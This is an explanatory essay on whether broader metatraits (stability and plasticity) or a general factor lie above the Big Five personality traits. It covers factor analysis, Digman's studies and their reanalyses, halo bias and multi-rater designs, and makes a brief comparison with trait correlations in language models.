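# Stability and plasticity: two broad factors between the Big Five and a general factor of personality, and their possible counterpart in language models

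## What would a level of personality above the Big Five be?

The Big Five are the broad personality traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) and openness, which some psychologists call intellect. They are the most widely used description of how people differ in personality. In the hierarchy of traits, they sit above narrower ones such as talkativeness and tidiness. Ratings of people show that the five are correlated, although psychologists first thought they were independent and at the top of the hierarchy. People who score high on agreeableness also tend to score somewhat high on conscientiousness and emotional stability, and people who score high on extraversion tend to score a little higher on openness.

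One explanation is that two broader traits, which psychologists call metatraits, lie above the five. Stability, or alpha, is what emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness have in common. Plasticity, or beta, is what extraversion and openness have in common. Neither name refers to how constant or changeable a trait is over time. Some psychologists instead put a single general factor of personality at the top, running from undesirable to desirable on every trait. Others think there is no higher level, and that the appearance of one comes from people's habits in answering questionnaires or from faults in the questionnaires themselves.

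The same question arises for language models, because training that shifts one good or bad trait in a model often shifts others too. These traits may vary along a single dimension from good to bad or along several, and some of the apparent shift may come from how researchers measure them.

### The five traits

The Big Five began as a study of words. Researchers reasoned that if a difference between people matters in daily life, the language will have a word for it, so a dictionary should hold a fairly complete list of traits. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) traces the search for those traits. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English terms. Raymond Cattell reduced a subset of 4,500 to 35 variables, mainly because the calculations for a larger set were not feasible in the 1940s. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and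 Raymond Christal reanalysed ratings on Cattell's variables from eight samples and found five recurring groups. Lewis Goldberg later named them the Big Five, using "Big" to mean that each one is very broad.

Reports from 375 undergraduates about their own behaviour illustrate the traits. Extraverted students more often introduced themselves to strangers at a party, agreeable students more often consoled an upset friend, and conscientious students more often arrived early or on time for appointments. Emotionally stable students more often took it easy, and those high in openness more often took the time to learn something for the joy of it.

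### Correlations, factors and loadings

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from -1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Its square is the share of variance the two sets have in common, so scores that correlate at .50 share 25 per cent of their variance.

Factor analysis starts from the correlations among many measured variables, such as the items of a questionnaire, and looks for a smaller number of unobserved variables that could have produced them. These are the factors. People who call themselves talkative mostly call themselves outgoing too, and seldom quiet, and a single factor of extraversion would account for all three answers. The standard equation, which appears in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, is

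X − μ = LF + ε

where X holds people's scores on the measured variables, μ the averages of those variables, F each person's position on the factors, and ε whatever the factors leave unexplained. L holds the loadings. A loading is the strength of the relation between one variable and one factor, usually between -1 and 1.

If every variable is scaled to have a variance of 1 and two variables share only one factor, each score is a loading times the factor, plus a leftover. The leftovers are unrelated to each other, so the correlation between the two variables is the product of their loadings. If the variables load on two different factors, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors.

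Researchers can apply factor analysis to scores on factors as well as to questionnaire items, and the factors they find among those scores are called higher-order factors. Cattell, who let his factors correlate, ended with a questionnaire that measured 16 of them, and the higher-order factors of those 16 look something like the Big Five. A level above the Big Five would come from repeating this step with Big Five scores. Almost any set of correlated scores will yield a factor, so researchers need other evidence to show that the factor corresponds to anything in people.

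The equation also has no single solution. If each variable is a point in space and each factor is an axis, rotating the axes changes the loadings but not the correlations the model reproduces. The researcher therefore has to choose a position for the axes, usually one where each variable loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the rest. *Orthogonal* rotation keeps the axes at right angles, so the factors are uncorrelated. *Oblique* rotation lets the angle vary. The correlation between two factors is the cosine of the angle between their axes, so axes 60 degrees apart give a correlation of .5.

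Much of the work behind the Big Five used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, with the components constrained to be uncorrelated. Schimmack, in Replication Index's *When personality psychologists are high* (2019), concludes that the five came out independent because the method required it. Their zero correlation is therefore not evidence that the traits are unrelated in people.

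### Why uncorrelated factors give correlated scales

In most research, psychologists use scales, which are simple averages of answers, rather than the factors themselves. The Big Five Inventory, a common questionnaire of 44 short statements, has an extraversion scale that averages eight of them, including "Is talkative" and, with the scoring reversed, "Tends to be quiet". Each statement counts equally and towards only one trait.

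An item such as "adventurous" reflects extraversion and also some openness. In an orthogonal factor analysis, the item can load on both factors while the factors stay uncorrelated. But a questionnaire scores each item on only one scale. If "adventurous" is assigned to extraversion, the whole answer goes into the extraversion average, including the part that reflects openness. Enough items like this will make the two scales correlate even though the factors do not.

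A respondent's wish to look good affects the averages in the same way. Schimmack fitted a model to an online sample's answers to a 100-item questionnaire, with one factor for each trait and another for favourable self-description. The extraversion scale was related at .88 to the extraversion factor and at .37 to favourable self-description. For openness, the figures were .75 and .40. The scales measure the factors fairly well, but a correlation between two scales may come from the traits, the items or the rater.

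### A worked example

Suppose the two metatraits exist and nothing else links the five traits. In this example, emotional stability loads .7 on stability, and agreeableness and conscientiousness each load .6. Extraversion loads .6 on plasticity, and openness loads .5. Agreeableness and conscientiousness then correlate at .6 × .6 = .36, and extraversion and openness at .6 × .5 = .30. Agreeableness and extraversion belong to different metatraits, so their correlation also depends on the correlation between the metatraits. It is 0 if stability and plasticity are uncorrelated, and .6 × .5 × .6 = .18 if they correlate at .5.

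| Pair of traits | Metatraits independent | Metatraits correlate .5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability and agreeableness | .42 | .42 |
| Emotional stability and conscientiousness | .42 | .42 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .36 | .36 |
| Extraversion and openness | .30 | .30 |
| Emotional stability and extraversion | 0 | .21 |
| Emotional stability and openness | 0 | .18 |
| Agreeableness and extraversion | 0 | .18 |
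| Agreeableness and openness | 0 | .15 |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0 | .18 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | 0 | .15 |

Researchers have to work from correlations back to loadings. This works for stability. Multiplying emotional stability's two correlations (.42 × .42) and dividing by the correlation between the other two traits (.36) gives .49, whose square root is emotional stability's loading of .7. The loadings for plasticity are less certain because, if the metatraits are independent, they have to be estimated from a single correlation of .30, which fits loadings of .6 and .5 as well as .75 and .4.

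Real correlations are smaller than these. John and colleagues gave three questionnaires to 829 people and averaged the results. With neuroticism reversed, each of the three pairs within stability correlated .26, while extraversion and openness correlated no higher than .20. Emotional stability and extraversion correlated .25, almost as much as the pairs within stability, which two independent metatraits cannot produce. Park, Wiernik and colleagues (2020) pooled many studies and found that features of the questionnaire were among the main influences on how strongly the five traits correlate.

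Published loadings can be much higher. In *The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality*, emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness load .82, .75 and .64 on stability, and openness and extraversion load .85 and .69 on plasticity. These loadings are on principal components, which also include variance that a trait doesn't share with the others, so the product rule does not hold for them. For example, two traits that correlate only .20 each load .77 on the component they form.

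### The rival accounts

The most skeptical answer is that there is no higher factor and the correlations are too small to call for one. John and colleagues take this view, pointing out that traits that correlate .26 share less than 10 per cent of their variance (about 7 per cent). But shared variance understates the effect of a common cause. Two traits that each load .51 on a factor will correlate .26, and the factor then accounts for 26 per cent of the variance in each. Correcting for measurement error in the questionnaires, using the reliabilities John and colleagues report, also raises the correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness to about .32. A metatrait of this size would still leave most of the variance in each trait unexplained, but the small correlations alone do not rule it out.

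If the two-factor account is correct, traits correlate clearly within each group and weakly or not at all between the groups, roughly as in the middle column of the table. DeYoung and Peterson (2002) built on this pattern, which John Digman had found across 14 earlier studies.

Supporters of a general factor look at the right-hand column and ask why the metatraits themselves correlate. Musek (2024) describes a "Big One" above stability and plasticity, with the desirable end of all five traits at its high end. In the worked example, a general factor on which both metatraits load .71 would produce their correlation of .5. Agreeableness would then load .6 × .71 = .42 on the general factor. Half of its correlation of .36 with conscientiousness would come from the general factor, and half from the part of stability that the general factor doesn't explain. Loadings of 1 and .5 would also produce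 a correlation of .5, and the metatraits could correlate at .5 with no factor above them. The ratings cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers turn to outside evidence, such as the link between the general factor and supervisors' ratings of job performance that van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010) reported in *The General Factor of Personality*.

Halo is the effect of a rater's overall good or bad opinion of someone on that rater's scores for every trait. Someone who likes a colleague will rate the colleague as kinder, more punctual, calmer, livelier and cleverer. Halo would produce much the same picture even if people had no general factor. Because it raises all ten correlations in the table together, it is the most direct alternative to the general factor. It is a weaker explanation for why emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate more strongly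 than the rest, unless raters' opinions affect those three scores more. If halo fully explains the correlations, they should disappear when one person rates agreeableness and a different person rates conscientiousness.

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements regardless of their content, could also affect the correlations between traits. John and colleagues added a factor for it to each of their three questionnaires, and the average correlation between different traits did not change, so acquiescence explains little of the correlation in those questionnaires.

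Blended items, like "adventurous" above, could produce both the correlations and the two groups. Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2009) argue in *Higher-order factors of personality* that if enough items mix two unrelated traits in the same direction, the scales will correlate exactly as they would under a higher factor. Only data on the items or narrow traits beneath the scales can distinguish the two explanations. Schimmack suggests that a common cause is plausible if nearly all openness items also load on extraversion, but that the item itself is the more likely cause if only "adventurous" does.

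Several of these accounts can be true at once, so testing them one at a time is risky. A study that removes halo may leave the blended items in place, or vice versa. In *Are the metatraits fact or artifact?*, DeYoung, Tai and colleagues (2026) controlled for acquiescence, rater bias and blended items at the same time, in American and Croatian samples. The Big Five still correlated in the two groups that define stability and plasticity, but those two factors did not consistently correlate with each other.

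## What did Digman find, and how did alpha and beta become stability and plasticity?

In *Higher-order factors of the Big Five* (1997), the psychologist John Digman analysed correlations among the Big Five from 14 studies, five of children and adolescents and nine of adults. The studies used several questionnaires and included both self-ratings and observers' ratings. The samples ranged from 70 to 1,040 people and totalled 4,496. Each study contributed a correlation matrix, a table of the ten correlations among the five traits.

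Digman ran an exploratory factor analysis on the matrices, so he did not decide beforehand which traits belonged together. Two factors appeared in every study. Emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness loaded mainly on one, which Digman provisionally called alpha. Extraversion and openness loaded mainly on the other, beta.

DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins (2002), in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity*, repeated the analysis with 245 university students and 222 other people from the area around the University of Toronto. Their loadings resemble the averages that Digman reported for adults:

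| Trait | Digman, adults: alpha / beta | Toronto students: alpha / beta | Toronto community: alpha / beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .64 / .20 | .67 / .11 | .53 / -.06 |
| Agreeableness | .57 / .08 | .56 / .17 | .46 / .32 |
| Conscientiousness | .47 / .20 | .53 / .06 | .54 / .32 |
| Extraversion | .17 / .60 | .34 / .48 | .13 / .56 |
| Openness | .07 / .57 | .02 / .48 | .06 / .66 |

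Every trait loads more strongly on the factor expected from Digman's result, though extraversion fits less clearly among the students. Their scores in the table are averages of two questionnaires, and on one of these, a list of adjectives, extraversion loaded .33 on alpha and only .26 on beta.

The loadings also show that the two factors leave out most of the variance in the Big Five. Digman's method kept the factors uncorrelated, so the sum of a trait's two squared loadings is the share of its variance that they explain. For Digman's adults, this is about 45 per cent for emotional stability, 26 per cent for conscientiousness and 35 per cent on average across the five. Two people with the same alpha and beta scores could therefore still differ a good deal on every one of the Big Five.

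Digman followed the exploratory analysis with a confirmatory one, in which the researcher states in advance which traits load on which factor and then checks how closely that model reproduces the observed correlations. Digman tested one model for the children and adolescents and another for the adults, and reported generally excellent results.

Digman read alpha as socialisation. On this view, kind, reliable and even-tempered people have learned to live by the rules of their society. He read beta as personal growth, since outgoing and curious people tend to seek out experiences that change them. Both ideas were already common in older theories of personality, and he thought many theorists had considered one or both factors.

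### The 2005 reanalysis

In 2005, *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* described problems in Digman's analyses and refitted the two-factor model to the same 14 matrices. For almost all of them, the model produced an improper solution, a poor fit or both. Schimmack also reports, in Replication Index, that some of Digman's confirmatory results were false and that later researchers could not reproduce them.

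A poor fit means that the correlations the model predicts are too far from the observed ones. An improper solution is a set of estimates that could not be true of any group of people. The usual sign is a loading above 1. If a trait has a variance of 1 and loads 1.2 on its only factor, the factor explains 1.44 (1.2 squared) of that variance and leaves -.44 unexplained. A variance can't be negative because it is an average of squared numbers. The software still reports this estimate because it brings the model closest to the data.

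Chance can produce such a result even when the model is correct. In the earlier worked example, emotional stability's loading of .7 depended partly on the correlation of .36 between agreeableness and conscientiousness. If that correlation fell below about .18 while emotional stability's correlations with the two traits stayed the same, the loading would rise above 1. In a sample of 70 people, a true correlation of .36 would come out that low about one time in 20 because of sampling error.

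An improper solution in one small sample is therefore weak evidence against the metatraits. Improper solutions or poor fit in nearly all of 14 samples are harder to attribute to chance, but they result partly from the model's design, because beta has only two traits.

### Why two traits cannot pin down a factor

As in the worked example, the single correlation between extraversion and openness gives only the product of their loadings on beta, so many pairs of loadings fit it equally well.

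Researchers can work out extraversion's and openness's separate loadings on beta if they let alpha and beta correlate. Extraversion's correlation with agreeableness is then extraversion's loading on beta, times the correlation between the metatraits, times agreeableness's loading on alpha. Openness's correlation with agreeableness has the same form, with openness's loading on beta in place of extraversion's. Dividing one correlation by the other leaves the ratio of the two beta loadings. This ratio and their product determine each loading.

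But extraversion's loading on beta now depends on how extraversion correlates with agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, none of which belongs to beta. If the metatraits hardly correlate, the ratio is also one small, uncertain number divided by another.

Digman's matrices illustrate this effect. They are now a public data set in metaSEM, a package for the statistics program R. The package's documentation, *Factor Correlation Matrices of Big Five Model from Digman (1997)*, includes code for fitting the two-factor model to the pooled studies. The table gives the results beside those from the Toronto students.

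| Sample | Extraversion's loading on beta | Openness's loading on beta | Product of the two | Correlation of alpha and beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 studies, allowing for differences between them | .69 | .64 | .44 | .39 |
| Nine adult studies | .97 | .43 | .42 | .35 |
| Five studies of children and adolescents | .15 | 3.29 | .50 | .12 |
| Toronto students | .95 | .29 | .28 | .45 |

Among Digman's samples, the product of the extraversion and openness loadings on beta stays between .42 and .50, while the separate loadings vary widely. The solution for children and adolescents is improper. In the fitted model, openness correlates about .3 with the three alpha traits, and extraversion correlates .02 or less with them. Openness therefore has to load more than 20 times as heavily on beta as extraversion does, which, with a product of .50, requires a loading of 3.29. The unexplained variance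 in openness is then 1 - 3.29², or nearly -10, and a variance cannot be negative. The documentation warns that the estimates for the younger participants are problematic. Even with 3,658 adults, the 95 per cent confidence interval for extraversion's loading runs from .87 to 1.11, so it includes impossible values above 1.

When all 14 studies are pooled, the model fits the average correlations well and gives sensible loadings, all between .57 and .77. But for each of the ten correlations, 84 to 95 per cent of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than sampling error. Digman and the 2005 reanalysis may therefore both be partly right, because the two groups of traits appear in the average, but a model that fits the average can still fail in most of the separate matrices. The pooled correlation of .39 between alpha and beta counts against treating them as independent,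 at least in ratings of this kind.

The same weakness affects a later criticism of the Toronto study. Replication Index's *More Madness than Genius* (2022) concludes that beta in that study is nearly identical with extraversion. Extraversion's loading of .95 does mean that the two share 90 per cent of their variance. But the loading fell to .72 when DeYoung and colleagues repeated the analysis with the adjective list alone, and in the exploratory analysis extraversion and openness each loaded .48. On the adjective list, extraversion correlated between .19 and .27 with the three alpha traits, while openness correlated between -.07 and .18. That gap produces a high loading for extraversion in the model, whatever extraversion and openness have in common. The .95 is therefore poor evidence for deciding whether beta is just extraversion or something broader.

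Measuring more of the narrower traits within extraversion and openness would help, because beta would then have more than two indicators. Having several people rate each person would also help, by removing the effects of individual raters. Colin DeYoung, the psychologist who has done most to develop the two-factor account, still credits Digman with discovering the metatraits but relies on later studies with several raters to show how they relate. In 2026, DeYoung and colleagues also tested the factors using pooled results from many studies, ratings on trait words and questionnaires built to measure the Big Five.

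### From socialisation to stability

The names stability and plasticity come from the 2002 Toronto paper. DeYoung and colleagues accepted Digman's two groups of traits but objected to the names socialisation and personal growth, which describe things that happen to people over a lifetime and so suggest outcomes rather than basic tendencies. The Big Five are partly heritable, and the two groups seem to appear too early to result from much personal growth. The paper cites a study by Abe and Izard (1999), who recorded the facial expressions of 18-month-old children during a standard test in which a parent leaves the room and returns. When the children were three and a half, parents rated those who had shown more negative emotion differently on emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Strong positive emotion predicted extraversion and openness.

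Digman had allowed for some of this, writing that children almost certainly differ in how easily they take to socialisation, because of their genes or their circumstances before birth and in early life. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the change of name suggests. A calm child who controls impulses well will be easier to bring up, and a good upbringing may in turn strengthen that control, but factor loadings can't show which comes first.

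The new names came from work on artificial neural networks, which are computer models that learn from examples. Stephen Grossberg had noticed that networks trained to sort objects into categories often collapsed when they were given a new object that combined features of familiar ones, because learning it disturbed the categories they already had. He concluded in 1987 that such a system needs one part that preserves what it has learned and another that adjusts to what is new. He called the first requirement stability and the second plasticity.

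DeYoung and colleagues argued that people face the same problem. They described stability as steadiness in mood (emotional stability), relationships (agreeableness) and motivation (conscientiousness). Plasticity is the tendency to explore that extraversion and openness share, mostly through action in extraverts and mostly through thought in open people. They also proposed that serotonin underlies stability and dopamine underlies plasticity, and reported that stable people conform more and plastic people less.

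The opposite of stability as a metatrait is instability, and the opposite of plasticity is rigidity, so a person can be high in both, low in both or high in only one. A drawback of the names is that they sound like opposites of each other in ordinary English. DeYoung and colleagues expected the two metatraits to support each other, because a settled life gives someone a safe base to explore from, and the ability to adapt helps keep a life settled when circumstances change. In their statistical models, the metatraits correlated .45 among the students and .53 in the community sample. DeYoung later came to think that this correlation comes mostly from the rater, and that stability and plasticity are nearly uncorrelated when measured well.

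The analogy with neural networks is a reason to expect two such tendencies in people, but it is not evidence that Digman's factors are those tendencies. The loadings are the same whatever the factors are called. Other psychologists have given similar factors different names. Olson (2005), for example, called them self-control and engagement, where engagement means how actively people involve themselves with the outside world and their own thoughts.

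### What each metatrait does

DeYoung (2014), in *Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, defined stability and plasticity in terms of cybernetics, the study of systems, such as thermostats, that pursue goals and correct themselves by feedback. DeYoung describes a person's pursuit of a goal as a cycle. A goal becomes active, and the person chooses an action, carries it out, interprets what happened, and compares the result with the goal. If the two don't match, the person tries again or gives up the goal.

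The cycle relies on stored goals, interpretations and strategies. Goals are states a person wants to bring about, interpretations are the person's understanding of their current situation, and strategies are ways of getting from that situation to the goal. DeYoung defines Stability as the protection of all three "from disruption by impulses", and Plasticity as exploration, which means creating new goals, interpretations and strategies.

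Both definitions concern what happens when events go against expectation. A surprise makes people less certain about what is happening and what they should do. DeYoung calls this uncertainty psychological entropy, and holds that people are ambivalent about it because the unknown is the source of everything bad or good that might happen to them. They need a way to keep going despite the threat and a way to find out whether there is anything to gain.

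DeYoung gives the example of a hungry person who opens the refrigerator and finds nothing worth eating. The person still has the goal of eating, and goes to a shop or a restaurant instead. This requires no exploration, because both strategies were already available. By contrast, someone who loses a job or a partner may have to abandon goals that organised years of their life. No existing strategy will work, so they have to explore to find new ones.

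Under this definition, stability includes restraining impulses towards pleasure, such as the wish to leave a dull task for an entertaining one, as well as a lack of fear. Very stable people are therefore less spontaneous. For DeYoung, this explains why three rather different traits should go together, since the same restraint that keeps anger or worry from taking over would also help people to be polite when provoked and to finish boring work. DeYoung takes emotional stability to be the strongest marker of the metatrait, as it is in Digman's adult loadings.

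He also looked for questionnaire statements that relate to each metatrait specifically. Low stability went with statements such as "Get out of control" and "Am not sure where my life is going". High plasticity went with "Look forward to the opportunity to learn and grow" and "Have a natural talent for influencing people". The second fits the definition less well, because influencing people counts as exploration only if exploration includes pursuing a social reward whose outcome is uncertain, as it does for DeYoung. But it is hard to think of any outgoing behaviour that such a broad definition would exclude, so it is hard to find behaviour that would prove the definition wrong.

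### Two people with opposite profiles

Two hypothetical people, Marta and Jonas, are each a few months into training as electricians. Marta is high in stability and low in plasticity, and Jonas is the reverse.

Marta and Jonas both fail a practice exam. Marta is annoyed, looks up the answers and goes back to her timetable the next morning. Jonas is upset for days and misses two classes. But one of the questions was about solar panels, and he stays up reading about them and starts to plan a business installing them. On DeYoung's account, Marta protects her goal from an impulse to give up or sulk. Jonas fails to protect his, but he also takes a small surprise as a reason to explore.

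Then the college closes. Marta stays fairly calm and applies for the same course at the only other college in the area. When that one turns her down, she has no idea what to try next and applies again. Jonas takes the news much harder, but within a week he has found an apprenticeship, thought about moving abroad and written to a solar company. He may not be pursuing any of these in six months. Marta does better than Jonas when the situation rewards persistence, but worse when it calls for a new plan. The definitions of stability and plasticity predict these fairly specific differences, which socialisation and personal growth would not.

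Stability and plasticity are harder to tell apart in a single act. When Jonas stops studying for the exam, an observer can't tell whether the cause is low stability or high plasticity, because both lead people to drop their plans. Similarly, Marta may keep to her timetable because she resists distractions or because nothing else occurs to her. The observer has to know what happened next. A person low in both metatraits would stop studying and put nothing in its place. DeYoung draws a related distinction between learning what not to do, which is typical of anxious people after a failure, and learning that produces something new. A person high in both metatraits would read about solar panels in the evening and still turn up to class. DeYoung expects that whether exploration disrupts or serves a person's existing plans will depend on stability.

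A questionnaire item such as "I often abandon my plans" would therefore pick up both metatraits at once.

### Naming the combinations

Włodzimierz Strus and colleagues give names to combinations like Marta's and Jonas's. Their Circumplex of Personality Metatraits is a circle with alpha and beta as two axes at right angles. Two more axes run diagonally between them. Gamma runs from low on both metatraits to high on both. Delta runs from high plasticity with low stability to high stability with low plasticity. Strus, Łakuta and Cieciuch (2021), in *Anankastia or Psychoticism*, describe the eight ends of these axes:

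| End of axis | Stability and plasticity | Big Five profile | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-plus, stability | High stability | High emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness | Calm, benevolent, persevering |
| Gamma-plus, integration | High in both | High in all five | Content, warm, effective |
| Beta-plus, plasticity | High plasticity | High emotional stability, extraversion and openness | Exploratory, confident, inventive |
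| Delta-minus, sensation-seeking | High plasticity, low stability | High extraversion and openness, low agreeableness and conscientiousness | Impulsive, reckless, dominant |
| Alpha-minus, disinhibition | Low stability | Low emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness | Aggressive, easily frustrated |
| Gamma-minus, disharmony | Low in both | Low in all five | Distrustful, pessimistic, depressive |
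| Beta-minus, passiveness | Low plasticity | Low emotional stability, extraversion and openness | Timid, dependent, apathetic |
| Delta-plus, self-restraint | High stability, low plasticity | High agreeableness and conscientiousness, low extraversion and openness | Controlled, perfectionist, conventional |

Marta belongs near delta-plus and Jonas near delta-minus. In the circumplex, each is a recognisable type of person rather than just a pair of scores, as they would be in a hierarchy with stability and plasticity at the top. Strus and colleagues also place other traits on the circle, including those in the official classifications of personality disorder.

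The diagonal axes, gamma and delta, add no information to alpha and beta. If alpha and beta have the same variance, gamma is their sum divided by √2 and delta is alpha minus beta, divided by √2. The correlations don't favour either pair of axes, which is the rotation problem again. Peter Becker, whose term "Big Two" DeYoung and colleagues borrowed in 2002, rotated the axes of an earlier analysis by 45 degrees and got factors of mental health and behaviour control, which look much like gamma and delta. Strus and colleagues regard gamma as a reflection of the general factor of personality, but they place it beside alpha and beta instead of above them.

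The circle depends on alpha and beta being uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0, people vary as much along delta as along gamma. The pooled correlation of .39 in Digman's studies would mean about 2.3 times as much variance along gamma as along delta (1.39 ÷ .61), which would stretch the circle into an ellipse. If DeYoung is right that this correlation comes from raters, the circle may fit people's actual traits better than their questionnaire scores.

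The two accounts differ on emotional stability. DeYoung treats it as the core of stability. Strus and colleagues originally placed it there too, but in the revised circumplex they moved it to gamma, halfway between alpha and beta, which is why the table lists it at the high end of both. If they are right, emotional stability should correlate with extraversion and openness about as strongly as with agreeableness and conscientiousness. John and colleagues' data offer some support for this with extraversion, which correlated with emotional stability almost as strongly as the other two alpha traits did. There is much less support for openness. On the adjective list in the Toronto study, emotional stability correlated .40 with agreeableness, .27 with conscientiousness and -.07 with openness among the students, and .24, .30 and -.06 in the community sample. Digman's average adult loadings of .64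 on alpha and .20 on beta put emotional stability about 17 degrees from the alpha axis, well short of the 45 degrees the revised circumplex requires.

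## Do the two factors appear when several people rate the same person?

Most of the correlations behind alpha and beta come from questionnaires in which one person rated all five traits, so the rater's overall opinion of the person being rated (halo) may have inflated them. Multi-informant studies test this by collecting ratings of each person from several people, such as the person themselves, a friend and a parent.

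The two best-known studies disagree. Jeremy Biesanz and Stephen West's *Towards Understanding Assessments of the Big Five* (2004) found that the correlations among the five traits almost vanished when the ratings came from different people. Colin DeYoung's *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five in a Multi-Informant Sample* (2006) found both metatraits. Most later studies support DeYoung, but the correlations are usually smaller than in ratings by a single person, and the correlation between extraversion and openness varies a good deal with the questionnaire.

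### The multitrait-multimethod design

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod design in 1959. A researcher measures each of several traits with several methods and correlates all the scores. In personality research, the methods are usually different raters.

Suppose 200 students fill in a Big Five questionnaire about themselves, and a friend and a parent of each student fill it in about the student. Each student has 15 scores, and correlating every pair of scores across the students gives 105 correlations. Fifteen of these are between two raters' scores for the same trait, such as the friend's and the parent's scores for extraversion. They measure how well the raters agree. Another 30 are between different traits scored by the same rater. The remaining 60 are between different traits scored by different raters, such as the friend's score for extraversion and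 the parent's score for openness. These 60 matter most for the metatraits, because no single rater's opinion can produce them.

A simple equation shows why. A rater's score for one trait is

X = aT + bH + e

where T is the student's actual position on the trait, H is the rater's halo, and e is error. With X, T and H scaled to a variance of 1, a and b are loadings. Assume for now that trait, halo and error are unrelated and that each rater's halo is independent of every other rater's. If two traits have a true correlation of ρ, their scores correlate as follows:

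Same rater: a₁a₂ρ + b₁b₂

Different raters: a₁a₂ρ

The extra term, b₁b₂, is the effect of halo. A mother's high opinion of her son raises both of her ratings of him, but not the ratings his friend gives him.

The correlation between one rater's score on one trait and another rater's score on the other is still lower than ρ, because neither rater measures the traits perfectly. Two raters' scores for the same trait have a correlation of a², which measures their agreement. Dividing the correlation between different traits by the square root of the product of the two traits' agreement correlations corrects for the imperfect measurement and gives ρ.

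Suppose a is .7 and b is .5 for both traits, and the traits truly correlate .20. One rater's scores on the two traits will correlate .49 × .20 + .25, or about .35. One rater's scores on the first trait will correlate only .49 × .20 = .098 with another rater's scores on the second. The two raters' scores on the same trait will correlate .49, and dividing .098 by .49 recovers the true correlation of .20.

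Statistical models make this correction for all five traits at once. They treat what the raters agree on as the *latent* trait, which the researcher infers rather than observes, and estimate the correlations among the five latent traits.

### Biases that several raters share

The correction assumes that the raters' halos are independent, and they may not be. Two of a student's friends may have talked about the student, or the student may make the same good impression on both. The table continues the example, with a still at .7 and b at .5, and adds cases in which the two raters' halos correlate at .30.

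| True correlation between traits | Correlation between raters' halos | Same rater | Different raters | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .25 | 0 | 0 |
| .20 | 0 | .35 | .10 | .20 |
| 0 | .30 | .25 | .08 | .13 |
| .20 | .30 | .35 | .17 | .31 |

A modest overlap between raters' halo effects can create a latent correlation of .13 between unrelated traits. Adding more raters of the same kind would not fix this, because they would share the bias.

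Shared beliefs about personality can have a similar effect. Suppose a student's friend and mother both notice that the student is calm, and both assume that calm people are kind. Both will then rate the student slightly higher for kindness. Across many students, mothers' ratings of calmness will correlate with friends' ratings of kindness, even if calm people are no kinder than anyone else.

A halo effect shared by several raters would look like a general factor. Shared beliefs about which traits go together are a bigger problem for the two-factor account, since they could affect some pairs of traits more than others. If most people assume that calm people are also kind and reliable, that assumption could produce the stability factor in ratings from several people.

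Other limits of the design have the opposite effect. People behave differently in different settings, and a student may be irritable and rude at home but not at university. The mother would be right to rate the student low on both emotional stability and agreeableness. But because the friend never sees this behaviour, the model treats the link between the mother's two ratings as bias.

Poor agreement can also hide a real correlation. If the correlation between raters is only .16 for each trait, two traits with a true correlation of .30 will correlate about .05 across raters. In a sample of 256 people, chance alone moves a correlation by about .06, so the .05 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Correcting for the low agreement doesn't solve this, because dividing by .16 makes both the correlation and its sampling error more than six times as large.

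### Biesanz and West's two analyses

Biesanz and West compared two ways of repeating a measurement. In one analysis, 339 students rated themselves more than once, and their trait scores clearly correlated with one another. Repetition removes the effects of passing moods and careless answers, but students with a flattering view of themselves will rate themselves favorably every time. This analysis therefore can't separate real correlations between traits from a lasting halo effect.

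In the other analysis, 256 students rated themselves and were each rated by a peer and a parent. Different traits correlated .30 on average when one rater scored both, and .05 when different raters scored them. In the equation, a₁a₂ρ was therefore about .05, and halo, b₁b₂, accounted for the other .25.

Biesanz and West then tested whether the five traits had any latent correlations at all. They compared a model that fixed all ten correlations at 0 with a model that estimated them. A chi-square measures how much better the second model fits. The test has 10 degrees of freedom, one for each correlation, so chi-square would average 10 if the true correlations were all 0. It was 10.63, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 39 per cent of the time.

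A null result like this one is informative only if the study had enough power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Biesanz and West put their power at .99 if all ten latent correlations were .30, so the study is strong evidence against the possibility that every pair of traits is sizeably correlated.

The study had power of only about .70 to detect a single correlation of .30. On the usual assumptions, it would therefore have detected a correlation of .24 about half the time and one of .20 less than 40% of the time, so it could easily have missed a modest link between extraversion and openness.

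The average correlation of .05 is also weaker evidence against the metatraits than it seems. If stability and plasticity are uncorrelated, only four of the ten pairs of traits should correlate: the three pairs within stability, and extraversion with openness. The average would be .05 if those four pairs correlated at .125 across raters and the other six at 0. If raters agreed at .40, a correlation of .125 would correspond to a latent correlation of about .31.

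The chi-square test is better evidence because it responds to any pattern of correlations, not just their average. Based on the power figures, it would very probably have detected four latent correlations of .30 but might well have missed four of .20. Biesanz and West's results are therefore fairly compatible with weak metatraits but hard to reconcile with strong ones.

### DeYoung's four raters

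In DeYoung's 2006 study, 490 adults from a community sample rated themselves, and three other people rated each of them. The questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory, which consists of short phrases such as "Does a thorough job", and Gerard Saucier's Mini-Markers, a list of 40 adjectives.

The latent traits correlated in the expected groups. Emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness formed one factor, with emotional stability as the dominant trait, and extraversion and openness formed the other. The two metatraits were independent when several people rated the same person, but had correlated around .5 in the Toronto self-ratings. Halo would explain this difference. Anusic and colleagues later proposed the halo-alpha-beta model, which adds a halo factor to the two metatraits.

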